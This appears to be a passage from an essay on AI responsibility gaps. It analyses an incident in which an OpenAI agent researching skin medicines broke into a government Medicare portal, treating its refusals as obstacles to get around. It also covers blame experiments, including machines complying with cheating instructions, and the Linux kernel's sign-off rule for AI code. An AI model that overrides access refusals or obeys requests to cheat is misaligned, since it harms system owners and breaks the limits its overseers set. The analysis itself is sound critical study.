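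Matthias could reply that OpenAI as a company may have been able to foresee the intrusion even though no individual there could. The person who wrote the question about skin medicines asked for nothing improper. An engineer who left out a safeguard may have thought the network restrictions were enough, and whoever set those restrictions may have relied on the safeguards. If so, each of them might have an excuse, though on List's theory of group agency the company could still be responsible. Anyone who rejects that theory, as Velasquez does, has to identify the responsible individuals, and OpenAI has not published enough about its decisions for an outsider to do so.

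Premise 6 is the least secure, since the words "nobody else" rule out everyone the argument has not mentioned. Services Australia has some responsibility for the weakness of its portal, and regulators had left companies free to decide how to test such models. Neither fact would make up for a gap at OpenAI, but both cast doubt on the premise.

### Taking a risk knowingly

Many philosophers now deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who believe in one to specify when it occurs. People are ordinarily responsible for the risks they knowingly take, so someone who uses a machine knowing that it is unpredictable is not excused by being unable to predict what it does. He also asks why a gap would matter, and he rejects both the fear of its consequences and Sparrow's claim about just war.

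His reply fits OpenAI fairly well, since the company knew that the model lacked some safeguards. But knowingly taking a risk is not enough for blame. Surgeons take a risk with every operation, and a surgeon whose patient dies after a justified and careful one has done nothing wrong. OpenAI's blame therefore depends on whether its risk was reasonable, and the company has not published any estimate of that risk. The answer depends heavily on the number of runs. If an agent had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking into something during a run, an engineer might reasonably ignore the danger in any single run, but over a billion runs the company should expect about a thousand break-ins.

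One of the Australian recommendations would put something like Königs's view into law. Under it, a company would commit a "failure to prevent" offence if its AI model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the conduct. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government has agreed to consider the offence but has not created it.

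Daniel Tigard reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices. We can ask for reasons, attribute an act to someone's character, or impose sanctions, and one of these may be appropriate even when another isn't. People can demand reasons from a machine's developers and change the machine to behave better. In Australia, politicians questioned OpenAI in public and the company changed its safeguards.

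This answer to Matthias seems too easy, because he was worried about blame in particular. Suppose an agent deleted a patient's records and she missed a cancer treatment as a result. If the company told her that no one was to blame but that it had answered her questions and updated the software, she could fairly reply that it had only described the responsibility gap.

### A gap in control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), also deny that there are responsibility gaps, cases where blame ought to fall on someone but cannot. They argue that a harm that a machine causes is either blameless, like an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented, or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who should have made the machine safer.

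They think the real problem is a *control gap*. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, they build on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, which is control that responds to reasons. A machine has only causal control, since it affects what happens without understanding any reasons. But its designers should make it behave as if it had guidance control, at least well enough to keep the risk acceptable. A machine that falls short of that standard has a control gap.

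The Medicare agent had a clear control gap. It was very good at overcoming obstacles but very poor at recognizing when one was a prohibition. The portal's refusals would have given a human researcher a reason to stop, or to report that the figures were not public, but they only led the agent to look for another way in.

This is probably the most useful reply for people who build agents, because it identifies what they need to fix, but it is less useful to someone the agent has harmed. If OpenAI had reduced the risk to an acceptable level and the intrusion had happened anyway, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call it blameless. They may be right, but somebody would still have to pay for any damage, which would require something like strict liability.

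### Four different gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people have been using the term "responsibility gap" for several problems. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not solve the others.

| Gap | What is missing | The Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others could fairly blame or punish | Probably no gap for the company, though no one has faced charges |
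| Moral accountability | People who understand what the system did well enough to explain it and reflect on their own part | OpenAI reconstructed what the agent did but has not publicly explained why its training led it to go on after a refusal |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can get from public institutions | The government has released its recommendations and some correspondence but not its report |
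| Active responsibility | People who know their duties towards others before anything goes wrong, and are able and motivated to carry them out | Nobody at OpenAI seems to have had a clear duty to warn the government quickly |

The table shows why people who agree about the facts can disagree about whether there was a responsibility gap. Someone who wants a culprit may be satisfied with blaming OpenAI. An Australian who wants to know whether the government protected the website properly would face a greater obstacle because the report is unpublished, and that has nothing to do with the unpredictability of AI.

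Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems, and the organisations around them, for meaningful human control. They reject the common views that the gaps are inevitable, that they are nothing new, and that a single technical or legal fix will close them. At OpenAI, designing for meaningful human control would have included deciding, before the agent ran, whose job it was to notice an intrusion and whom that person had to tell.

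### Taking responsibility, and having too many people to hold responsible

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether a person can close one by taking responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed that a military commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejects this and argues that people can instead make themselves *answerable*, before or after the harm. He compares this to consent, which also changes what people owe one another simply because someone says so.

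The distinction is a good one, because a person can promise to explain something and be held to that promise, but she can't become guilty of it just by saying she is. Kwon made something like that promise when he flew to Sydney, apologised and took questions, although as far as anyone knew he had not trained the model or set its limits. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) described working with Australia on how to disclose such incidents as one way the company intended "to take accountability".

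But someone who is free to take responsibility is also free to decline it, as Altman declined to appear. A company can also choose which questions to answer. And if OpenAI was responsible all along, Kwon's apology acknowledged that responsibility, and it would be wrong to thank the company for volunteering.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener goes further and argues that the usual difficulty is an abundance of responsibility. Many people contribute to what an AI system does, and several may meet the conditions for being responsible for it. Here, those responsible might include the people who trained the model, decided which safeguards to leave out, gave it internet access, set the monitoring budget or approved all of this. They might also include some officials at Services Australia who had a part in leaving an old portal online.

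When many people share responsibility for an outcome, it can look from the outside as if nobody is responsible. If 30 people each have a small share, each can honestly say that others did more, and none may feel obliged to come forward. Outsiders can also blame whichever of them is most convenient, which helps explain why Rafaela Vasquez took so much of the blame for the Tempe crash. Australian politicians mostly avoided this problem by dealing with OpenAI as a whole. That was a sensible way to get an apology, but it leaves open whether anyone inside the company has had to account for a particular decision.

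### Supervisors and subordinates

Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) treats a machine like a self-driving car as a limited kind of agent. It pursues goals in one domain, but people set those goals and can stop or correct it. He argues that people who use such a machine act together with it, as a supervisor does with a subordinate, rather than leaving it to act alone. To find who is responsible, one should therefore ask who is supervising the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it serves and who can update it.

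In OpenAI's case, the answer to each of these questions is the company or someone in it. Nyholm's approach also deals well with the fact that nobody ordered the intrusion. If a manager tells an employee to get some figures, pays no attention to how he gets them and later learns that he broke into an office, she cannot excuse herself just by saying that she only asked for the figures.

The comparison fails on how to divide the blame. The employee in the example is responsible for the break-in, and the manager is to blame only for her own carelessness. An AI agent cannot bear the employee's share of the blame, so either its supervisor bears that share too, which could be harsh if she was careful, or nobody does, which is what Matthias and Sparrow feared. Nyholm's account identifies the people to ask, but it doesn't settle how much blame they deserve.

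OpenAI does not need such delicate treatment, because it did not supervise the agent carefully. Although it had a supervisor's authority over the agent, it did not discover what the agent had done until almost eight weeks later.

### The late disclosure

People at OpenAI knew about the intrusion by 12 August at the latest and could have told Australia that day, but they waited 29 days. The unpredictability of machines doesn't excuse the delay, because the staff made that decision themselves. They had both knowledge and control, so even someone who accepts all seven steps of the gap argument can still blame them for the delay.

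OpenAI's delay also left Services Australia unaware that anyone had found the weakness, which the agency's security team later confirmed was real. Someone with worse intentions could have used it in that time. The intrusion seems to have done little damage, so the silence afterwards may have been the more serious wrong.

OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, because its staff were searching many runs and a mistaken report would have caused alarm. But a government can start protecting a website before it has a full account of an intrusion. Kwon acknowledged this, saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information".

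He also explained that the staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Security researchers routinely report software flaws by writing to a public mailbox, but that practice does not suit a company whose own agent has used a flaw to get into a government's files. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have recognised in time that its situation was different, which is an understandable mistake, but the company is still to blame for it.

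The government caused further delays, for which OpenAI is only partly responsible. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and Services Australia's security team first saw it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, during what the agency calls a daily sweep of the mailbox. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A phone call from OpenAI to a senior official would probably have avoided much of the delay, but an agency that invites the public to report security problems should read the reports promptly.

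OpenAI apparently broke no reporting law in Australia. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone. Fortune (2026), writing about another incident involving OpenAI's agents, found no duty to report in US legislation, whereas the EU's AI Act gives providers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report serious incidents and two days to report the most serious ones.

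Albanese said that the recommendations he had accepted "include mandatory AI company reporting", but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to put its AI legislation before parliament in 2027. Until it passes, a company that discovers its agent has accessed someone else's files in Australia can still decide when to tell the owner, unless some other law applies.

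## Experiments on whom people blame when a person and an AI act together

Australian politicians blamed a company for what its AI agent did, while Arizona prosecutors blamed the woman sitting in the car. The two cases differ in too many ways to show much about how people generally divide blame between a person and a machine. An experimenter can change just one detail of a story, such as whether a worker's partner is a colleague or an AI system.

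Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado cite work in which people blamed self-driving cars more than the humans in them, and other work in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same farming decision. Two sets of experiments from 2026, one of them by Carro and Lagnado, help explain the disagreement. Both used vignettes (short written stories) and recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

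### A mistake by a lending team

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a two-member bank team that assesses loan applications and decides how much to lend. Some participants read that both members were human, and others read that one was "an Artificial Intelligence system". An audit then found the team responsible for a mistake, but participants never learned which member had made it. They divided responsibility by moving a slider between the two members. The scores below are the human member's share out of 100. For all-human teams, they are the share assigned to the participant or to the employee in the same position.

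| Study | Participants | The team's mistake | Whose share | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | The participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 602 in all | Falsifying a client's finances | An employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | | Wrong file numbers | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Lending more than clients could repay | The participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
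| 4 | 601 in all | Discriminatory lending | The participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | | Discriminatory lending | An employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The human's share was always larger with an AI partner, by 7 to 13 points. (Nyilasy and colleagues' summary gives the largest gap as 14 points, but their statistical tests fit 13.) It made almost no difference whether the team had falsified a client's finances or mixed up file numbers.

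Nyilasy and colleagues find it remarkable that people held even themselves more responsible when their partner was an AI system, since people usually try to deflect blame and are often quick to blame an algorithm. But participants still favoured themselves. In Study 1, those with an AI partner took slightly less than half of the responsibility. In Study 4, they gave themselves less responsibility than they gave an employee called Jo in the same position.

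People also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the story about falsified finances, the answers were about twice as spread out when one member was an AI system. With two human members, most people left the slider near the middle, which is sensible when the story gives no reason to suspect either one.

The slider may have produced part of the effect. Any responsibility participants took away from the AI system had to go to the human, because they could not assign it to the bank, the software supplier or nobody. From Study 2 onwards, the score was an average of three questions: on whom the outcome mainly depended, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. Someone who thinks it is pointless to punish software has to move the last slider towards the human, even if she suspects that the software made the mistake. Study 1 asked only who was more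 responsible, and its gap was 7 points, compared with 10 for the same story in Study 4. That difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the punishment question inflated the later scores.

### The test of perceived autonomy

Nyilasy and colleagues think people blame the human because they see the AI system as less autonomous. On this account, people assume the system works within limits others have set, and conclude that only the human could have decided differently.

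To test this, the researchers asked participants in Study 2 six further questions, such as which member had more freedom in planning the work and which had more opportunity to decide without consulting anyone. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. Having an AI partner raised the human's perceived autonomy by 17.6 points. Among people who had read about the same kind of team, each extra point of perceived autonomy went with about 0.3 extra points of responsibility. Multiplying the two gives roughly 5.3 points, a little under half of the AI partner's total effect of 12.2 points on the human's responsibility. Perceived autonomy leaves the other 6.8 points unexplained.

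Even this share is uncertain. The researchers assigned only the partners at random, so the link between participants' beliefs about autonomy and their ratings of responsibility is only a correlation. Participants also rated responsibility first, so some may have described the employee as free to choose in order to justify having held him responsible.

Two other explanations had less support. One was that working with AI makes people feel replaceable, so they claim ownership of mistakes to feel that they matter. In Study 3, participants reported how much their partner made them feel devalued or doubt their abilities. Their answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team, and people who felt more threatened took *less* responsibility.

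The other explanation was that people excuse an AI system because they think it has less of a mind. Participants in Study 4 rated their partner's ability to tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. They gave the AI system about 3.6 on a seven-point scale and the colleague between 4.6 and 5, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people care more about the AI system's place in the organisation than about its mental abilities. They may be right, but Study 4 did not measure perceived autonomy, so no study compared the two explanations directly. The ratings also averaged moral understanding with memory, which most people would expect a computer to have. If only moral understanding affects blame, the averaging could have hidden its effect.

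### An AI system that robs a bank

In the stories Carro and Lagnado gave participants, an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. Participants rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily or blame neither.

In the first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked the system to "generate money quickly" and that the system had decided by itself to hack the bank. They rated the AI system's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. The second study compared three levels of AI agency, which differed in who set the goal and who chose the means. Between 52 and 56 people judged each version.

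| AI agency | What happened | Causality: Brown | Causality: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Brown told the AI to make money by hacking the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Medium | Brown asked for money, and the AI chose to hack the bank | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| High | Brown mentioned wanting funds for a political campaign, and the AI set out to get money and chose to hack the bank | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

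In the low version, people rated the AI system 62 for causing the losses but only 47 for blame, so they distinguished causal responsibility from moral responsibility. They also considered Brown more of a cause than the system that did the hacking. In an earlier experiment by Vanessa Cheung, Lagnado and a colleague, in which one person told another to do something wrong, participants generally picked the person who carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse an order but see an AI system as having little choice.

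The low and medium versions, however, differ in more than the system's autonomy. Brown is a criminal in the first and asks for nothing illegal in the second, which alone should reduce his blame. The medium and high versions mostly avoid this problem, and scores barely changed between them. If blame simply rose with autonomy, the system should have received more blame in the high version, where it also chose its own goal. Participants seem to have cared mainly about who decided to break into the bank, which the AI system did in both versions.

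Oddly, Brown still got 49 for blame when he had only talked about his political plans. Some participants may have felt that a human had to bear part of the blame, or chosen a number near the middle because they were unsure.

None of the stories included someone who approved the AI system's plan, as a user does at level 4 of Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy, so they don't show how much people would blame an employee who clicked "yes" to the hacking without reading the request.

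### When the human does the hacking

In their third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, with the AI system giving the instruction and Brown doing the hacking. When the system told him to hack the bank, the 78 people who read this version rated his blame at 87 and the system's at 57. When it told him only to make money and he chose the method, another 82 people rated his blame at 94 and the system's at 26.

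People blamed a human more than an AI system for playing the same part in the story. A human who chose to hack the bank got a blame rating of 94, while an AI system that did so got 74. For making the vague request for money, a human got 50 and an AI system got 26. This agrees with Nyilasy and colleagues' result, although in the medium version most people still blamed the AI system more than they blamed Brown. The comparison uses participants from two separate studies, and those in the second were about seven years older on average. Age seems unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points or more, but random assignment would have ruled it out.

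### Adding the developer and dividing the software

In the fourth study, participants also learned what the system's developer had done. In the low version, tests before release had shown that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. The 81 people who read this version rated Brown's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI system's at 49. In the medium version, the developer had not done enough safety testing. The 78 people who read this version rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI system's at 68 and Brown's at 36.

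Brown's 36 is lower than his 50 in the medium version without a developer. The drop is surprising because this version also made him look careless. He gave the system its task and went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to supervise it. The evidence is fairly weak, because the drop only just reached statistical significance and the comparison is again between separate studies. If the drop is real, a moral crumple zone may depend partly on what the public has heard about the company. People who knew only that Rafaela Vasquez was looking down would then probably blame her more than people who also knew that Uber had removed the second operator.

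Carro and Lagnado's last study divided the AI system into a language model, which worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which took the passwords and moved the money. About 80 people judged each version. When Brown had ordered the hacking, the two components got almost the same blame. When he had only asked for money, the tool got 79, the language model 70 and Brown 28.

Autonomy doesn't easily explain this result, since the language model turned a vague request into a plan to hack the bank yet got less blame than the tool that carried it out. Carro and Lagnado's explanation is that when both components are software, people blame the one closer to the harm. The story's wording may also have contributed, because it described the tool as acting "autonomously".

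Brown's score fell further when the software was described as two components than when the developer appeared, although this version added no new actions to the original story. The description alone seems to have made the user look less important. Someone writing an incident report could unintentionally have the same effect on readers.

### Why the results point in different directions

Nyilasy and colleagues' participants had to guess who made the mistake. They seem to have assumed that software generally does what people tell it to do, so the employee was more likely to have made the decision. Carro and Lagnado told their participants who chose the crime. In the medium version, the AI system "took the initiative" and chose it "autonomously". In the low version, Brown chose it, and people blamed him more, as they had blamed the human in the lending team.

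Both pairs of results make sense if people look for whoever was free to make the harmful decision. Nyilasy and colleagues expected their effect might reverse if a story gave the AI system broad authority, and Carro and Lagnado's medium version comes close to testing that. But the studies also differ in the crime, the people involved and how participants answered. Carro and Lagnado never asked participants how autonomous or how much in control each party seemed, so they infer the importance of autonomy from the scores. Participants' explanations in the first study give some support, since about 20% mentioned autonomy, although 26% mentioned intentions or foreseeing the harm.

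If these results carry over to news stories, the wording of an account could determine whom readers blame. Amazon stressed that an engineer had overly broad permissions, while the Financial Times stressed that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment. Both can be true, but a reader of Amazon's statement would probably blame the engineer more.

These findings may not carry over to real decisions. The participants were English speakers, mostly from rich countries, who had read a few paragraphs and had nothing at stake. A real loan officer who accepted half the responsibility for discriminatory lending could lose her job, whereas the participants only had to move a slider. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister their studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their predictions and analyses before collecting data. This gives researchers more freedom to choose, even unconsciously,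 an analysis that supports their predictions. Study 1 would be weak evidence by itself, but the other three studies found clearer effects in the same direction.

### Vague instructions and cheating

Brown got much less blame when he asked for money without specifying how to get it. Someone who wants a dishonest result might therefore prefer to give a vague instruction. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can give a machine vague instructions. They preregistered their studies, and participants played for very small amounts of real money.

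Participants rolled a die ten times in private and received one cent for each point reported, so reporting a four as a six earned two extra cents. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine. Those who delegated instructed the machine in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for what the machine should report for each number rolled. Others picked one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from, one with honest reports, one with only sixes and one with occasional cheating. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

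About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That fell to about 75% with written rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did so whichever method they were offered, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues argue that people don't like to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them avoid spelling out the lie.

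The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the difference. The dial had seven settings, and participants counted as honest only if they chose the one at the accuracy end. Someone who chose a setting at random would count as honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed rate. Participants were probably not all choosing at random, since outright cheating also became more common relative to partial cheating with the two vaguer methods. But moving the dial one notch from full accuracy is less serious than writing a rule to turn every one into a six.

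In a third study, Köbis and colleagues tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how people usually instruct today's AI agents. They asked 390 people to write instructions for a human and for a machine. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating according to the people who wrote them, and 40% did according to independent readers. Both figures are far below the one for the dial, even though ordinary language lets people be as vague as they like. They found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

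The humans and machines differed more in how they responded to instructions. When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, although they were paid to follow instructions, while the machines overwhelmingly complied. The machines ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old models now, so the rates may be different today. The most effective remedy was to add a strongly worded ban on that particular kind of cheating to the user's instructions, but it is hard to write such bans for every task in advance. A fourth study tested the same things in a more realistic setting, in which people could evade tax.

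A manager who delegates to a machine instead of a person may therefore lose a safeguard without noticing. An employee told to "maximise profit" may ask what she means or refuse to do something dishonest. If a machine simply complies, she is the only person who could have stopped the cheating, yet Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that people will blame her less if her instruction was vague. People who suspected that she was vague on purpose would presumably blame her more, but the experiments did not test this.

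### Workers who answer for an AI system's decisions

Real bank employees already work in teams somewhat like the lending team in the vignettes. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. Six were doctors, five worked at banks, and five had jobs that involved automated scheduling, hiring or planning. The researchers found that workers' needs depended on who made the decision and who had to answer for it.

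The doctors saw AI as an *assistant*. It might flag a possible bleed on a scan, but the doctor made the decision and was accountable for it. Doctors wanted to know when the system was likely to be wrong and what other possibilities it had evaluated. Experts wanted brief signals they could check quickly, while trainees needed fuller explanations they could learn from.

At the banks, AI was an *arbiter* that approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain its decisions to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. One got a loan and the other did not, and he could only apologise. Staff wanted to know what had led to a refusal and what the customer could change. They also wanted a way to correct decisions that ignored important facts, such as a bankruptcy that followed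 a medical emergency.

For the last group, AI was a *manager*. It assigned shifts or made recommendations that workers normally had to follow, and they had to justify any departure. A restaurant worker wondered why the system always put the same colleague at the bar. An explanation of one day's assignment would not have helped him much, because he wanted to question the pattern. He also missed talking to managers and other workers, which the system had made less necessary.

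Lee and colleagues call the bankers' situation an "accountability-authority asymmetry", because the bankers answer for decisions they have no authority to make. In the terms used for the employee who booked the hall, they are accountable to customers but can't give the reasons for the decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues' results are most worrying in this situation, because a customer who doesn't know how the bank makes its decisions may assume that the banker had a choice.

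Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, and Lee and colleagues did not interview any customers. Each role belonged mostly to one kind of workplace, so some of the differences between roles may instead be differences between hospitals and banks. The systems were older than today's AI agents, as Lee and colleagues published another part of the same research sessions in 2024. But the bankers' difficulty does not depend on the technology, and it could get worse if an AI agent also negotiates the loan.

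### Whom people blame and who deserves it

Nyilasy and colleagues treat an equal split of blame as the correct answer to their lending story, because nothing in it indicates whether the employee or the AI system was at fault. An equal split would be a reasonable guess about who made the mistake, but it does not follow that each deserves half the blame. If software cannot properly be blamed, the AI system deserves none, but that does not make the employee guilty of whatever the software did. The managers who deployed the system without testing it for discrimination may be at fault, or nobody may be. A slider that divides blame between the two team members does not allow either answer.

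Carro and Lagnado say they aim to explain people's judgements, not prescribe them. But they also claim that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible even when an AI system had chosen the crime. This misses Matthias's argument that nobody *meets the conditions* for responsibility in such cases. People can still blame someone who doesn't meet those conditions, but the gap would remain and the blame would be unfair. For the same reason, a blame score of 74 for an AI system is not evidence that it deserves blame.

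People's judgments about blame still matter in practice. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causes often rely on common sense. Managers also rely on it when they decide whom to discipline. The lending experiments suggest that when nobody knows whether an employee or her AI system made a mistake, people are likely to suspect the employee. Before disciplining her, managers should find out what the system decided, what she could see at the time and whether she could have changed the decision.

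## The Linux kernel's rule, 2026: AI may write the code, a person must sign for it

The developers of the Linux kernel require somebody to sign for every change before they accept it. This avoids much of the difficulty faced by a bank that discovers a bad loan and may have trouble working out whether an employee or the software made the decision. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most web servers and every Android phone. Thousands of people contribute to it, many as part of their jobs at companies such as Google and Nvidia. They email proposed changes, called patches, to the maintainers who look after each part of the kernel. The maintainers pass the patches they accept to Linus Torvalds, who started the project in 1991.

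### What a signature certifies

Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name and email address. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports the project, says code without a proper sign-off cannot enter the main version. Torvalds introduced the practice in 2004, after a company called SCO claimed that Linux contained code it owned. The aim was to track "who did what" as a patch passed through several layers of maintainers, according to an older version of the kernel's instructions reproduced by the code-review tool Gerrit.

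A person who adds the line agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which appears in the kernel's guide *Sign your work*. She certifies that she wrote at least part of the code and has the right to submit it, that she based it on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that she is passing on, unchanged, code that somebody else has certified. She also accepts that the project may keep a public record of her sign-off indefinitely.

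The certificate covers only the right to submit code, so someone could truthfully sign for a patch that crashes every computer it runs on, or for one she doesn't understand. Under the project's rule on AI, signing commits a person to much more.

### The rule on AI assistants

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page forbids AI agents from adding sign-offs, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". Because this reason is legal, the developers could agree on the rule without deciding whether software has beliefs or could deserve blame.

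A companion page, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires contributors to understand everything they submit well enough to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the patch without detailed review. Contributors should also disclose which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result, and include the prompts if a few of them produced most of the code. The guidelines don't apply to trivial help such as spelling corrections. Maintainers can treat a generated patch like any other, ask for extra testing or refuse it outright.

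### The label that few people used

In 2025 Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, proposed adding configuration files for AI coding tools to the kernel. The news site LWN reported that another developer, Vlastimil Babka, called this "premature". He feared people would take the files as official approval of AI-written code and assume the configuration would take care of everything. The project's leading developers discussed the matter at their annual Maintainers Summit that December. Levin then wrote up their consensus in a patch called *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, which Torvalds merged in February 2026.

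The Linux kernel project also asked contributors, on the page it published with version 7.0, to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version, such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus".

Developers soon objected to the line. In July 2026 Jeff Layton proposed removing it, in a patch called *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He argued that not everyone followed the rule, that the line gave AI companies free advertising and that nobody had explained what the information was for. In the same discussion, Lorenzo Stoakes quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior developer, as wanting to get people to follow the rule instead. David Hildenbrand pointed out that he couldn't tell how someone had used AI when the tag was there, or whether they had used it when the tag was missing. The project then shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", which addressed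 only the advertising objection. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, noted in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags from patches even before that change.

On 8 October the Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the line altogether. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites LWN's count that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, about 10%, carried the line. One maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors use language models, and Torvalds thought many were ashamed to admit it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind by then, but that Laurent Pinchart argued the project should still set clear expectations even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied sarcastically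 that developers should then give up compilers, which translate their code into machine instructions, and write those instructions themselves.

The comparison with compilers is weak. A compiler translates decisions a developer has already made, whereas a language model may have chosen the whole approach, and reviewers have good reason to want to know when it has. But Torvalds is right that what matters is whether contributors understand their code, which a label doesn't show.

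The attribution section was gone from the page by early November. The companion guidelines still ask contributors to disclose their tools, but people who would not add a one-line tag seem unlikely to write a paragraph instead.

### One patch from start to finish

Suppose a developer called Ruth Keller learns that laptops crash when someone unplugs a certain network adapter while it is sending data. She asks a coding agent to investigate. The agent writes a short program that reliably triggers the crash, finds that the adapter's driver is using memory it has already released, and writes a 20-line fix and a test. Keller reads the fix, notices that it mishandles a rare error and rewrites four lines. She tries the corrected fix on her own adapter and emails it to Anders Holm, who maintains that group of drivers. He accepts it and sends it to Torvalds.

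| Line in the record | Whom or what it identifies | What it tells a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Keller | She submitted the patch as her own work |
| Fixes | An earlier change to the driver | Where the bug came from |
| Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests] | A language model, unnamed | The model helped to design, write and test the fix |
| Signed-off-by: Ruth Keller | Keller | She certifies the code's origin and, under the AI rule, has reviewed it and takes full responsibility |
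| Signed-off-by: Anders Holm | Holm | He certifies that he had the right to pass it on |

The words in square brackets follow a format that the developer Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested in July as an optional extra. Keller no longer has to include an Assisted-by line, but she should still describe the agent's part in the text that goes with the patch.

Six months later a server crashes, and an engineer traces the fault to one of the 20 lines. The project's version-control system shows which patch last changed that line and whose names are on it, so the engineer writes to Keller and Holm. Keller can explain what she was trying to do if she wrote the line herself, but if the agent wrote it, she has to explain it from her own review. If she can say only that the agent produced it that way, she should not have submitted the patch. Holm may have to explain why he accepted it, and he still has to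 repair the driver if Keller has left the project. The engineer doesn't write to the agent, though Keller may well use one to look for the mistake.

Keller's responsibility would be the same whether the agent had written two of the lines or all 20. Unlike the slider in the lending experiments, the kernel's record kept the machine's part separate from the person's responsibility. "Assisted-by" recorded that a machine had contributed, and "Signed-off-by" identifies a person who must answer for the result. Because of this separation, the project could abolish "Assisted-by" without changing "Signed-off-by".

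The record shows almost nothing about the agent's autonomy. It would look the same whether Keller had approved every command or left the agent to produce the patch unsupervised. The current page sets one limit, in a bug-fixing procedure that the developers added during 2026. The assistant should reproduce the bug, write and test a fix, and list anything it could not check. It must then leave the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself".

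In Feng and colleagues' terms, the rule requires one approval at the end and leaves the rest to the user. That timing is sensible because a bad patch can't crash anyone's server while it is still on Keller's laptop. But the rule protects only the kernel. An agent could break into a website while looking for information about the adapter, as OpenAI's agent did while researching skin medicines, and still give Keller a good patch.

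### Why an AI system cannot be an author in medical journals

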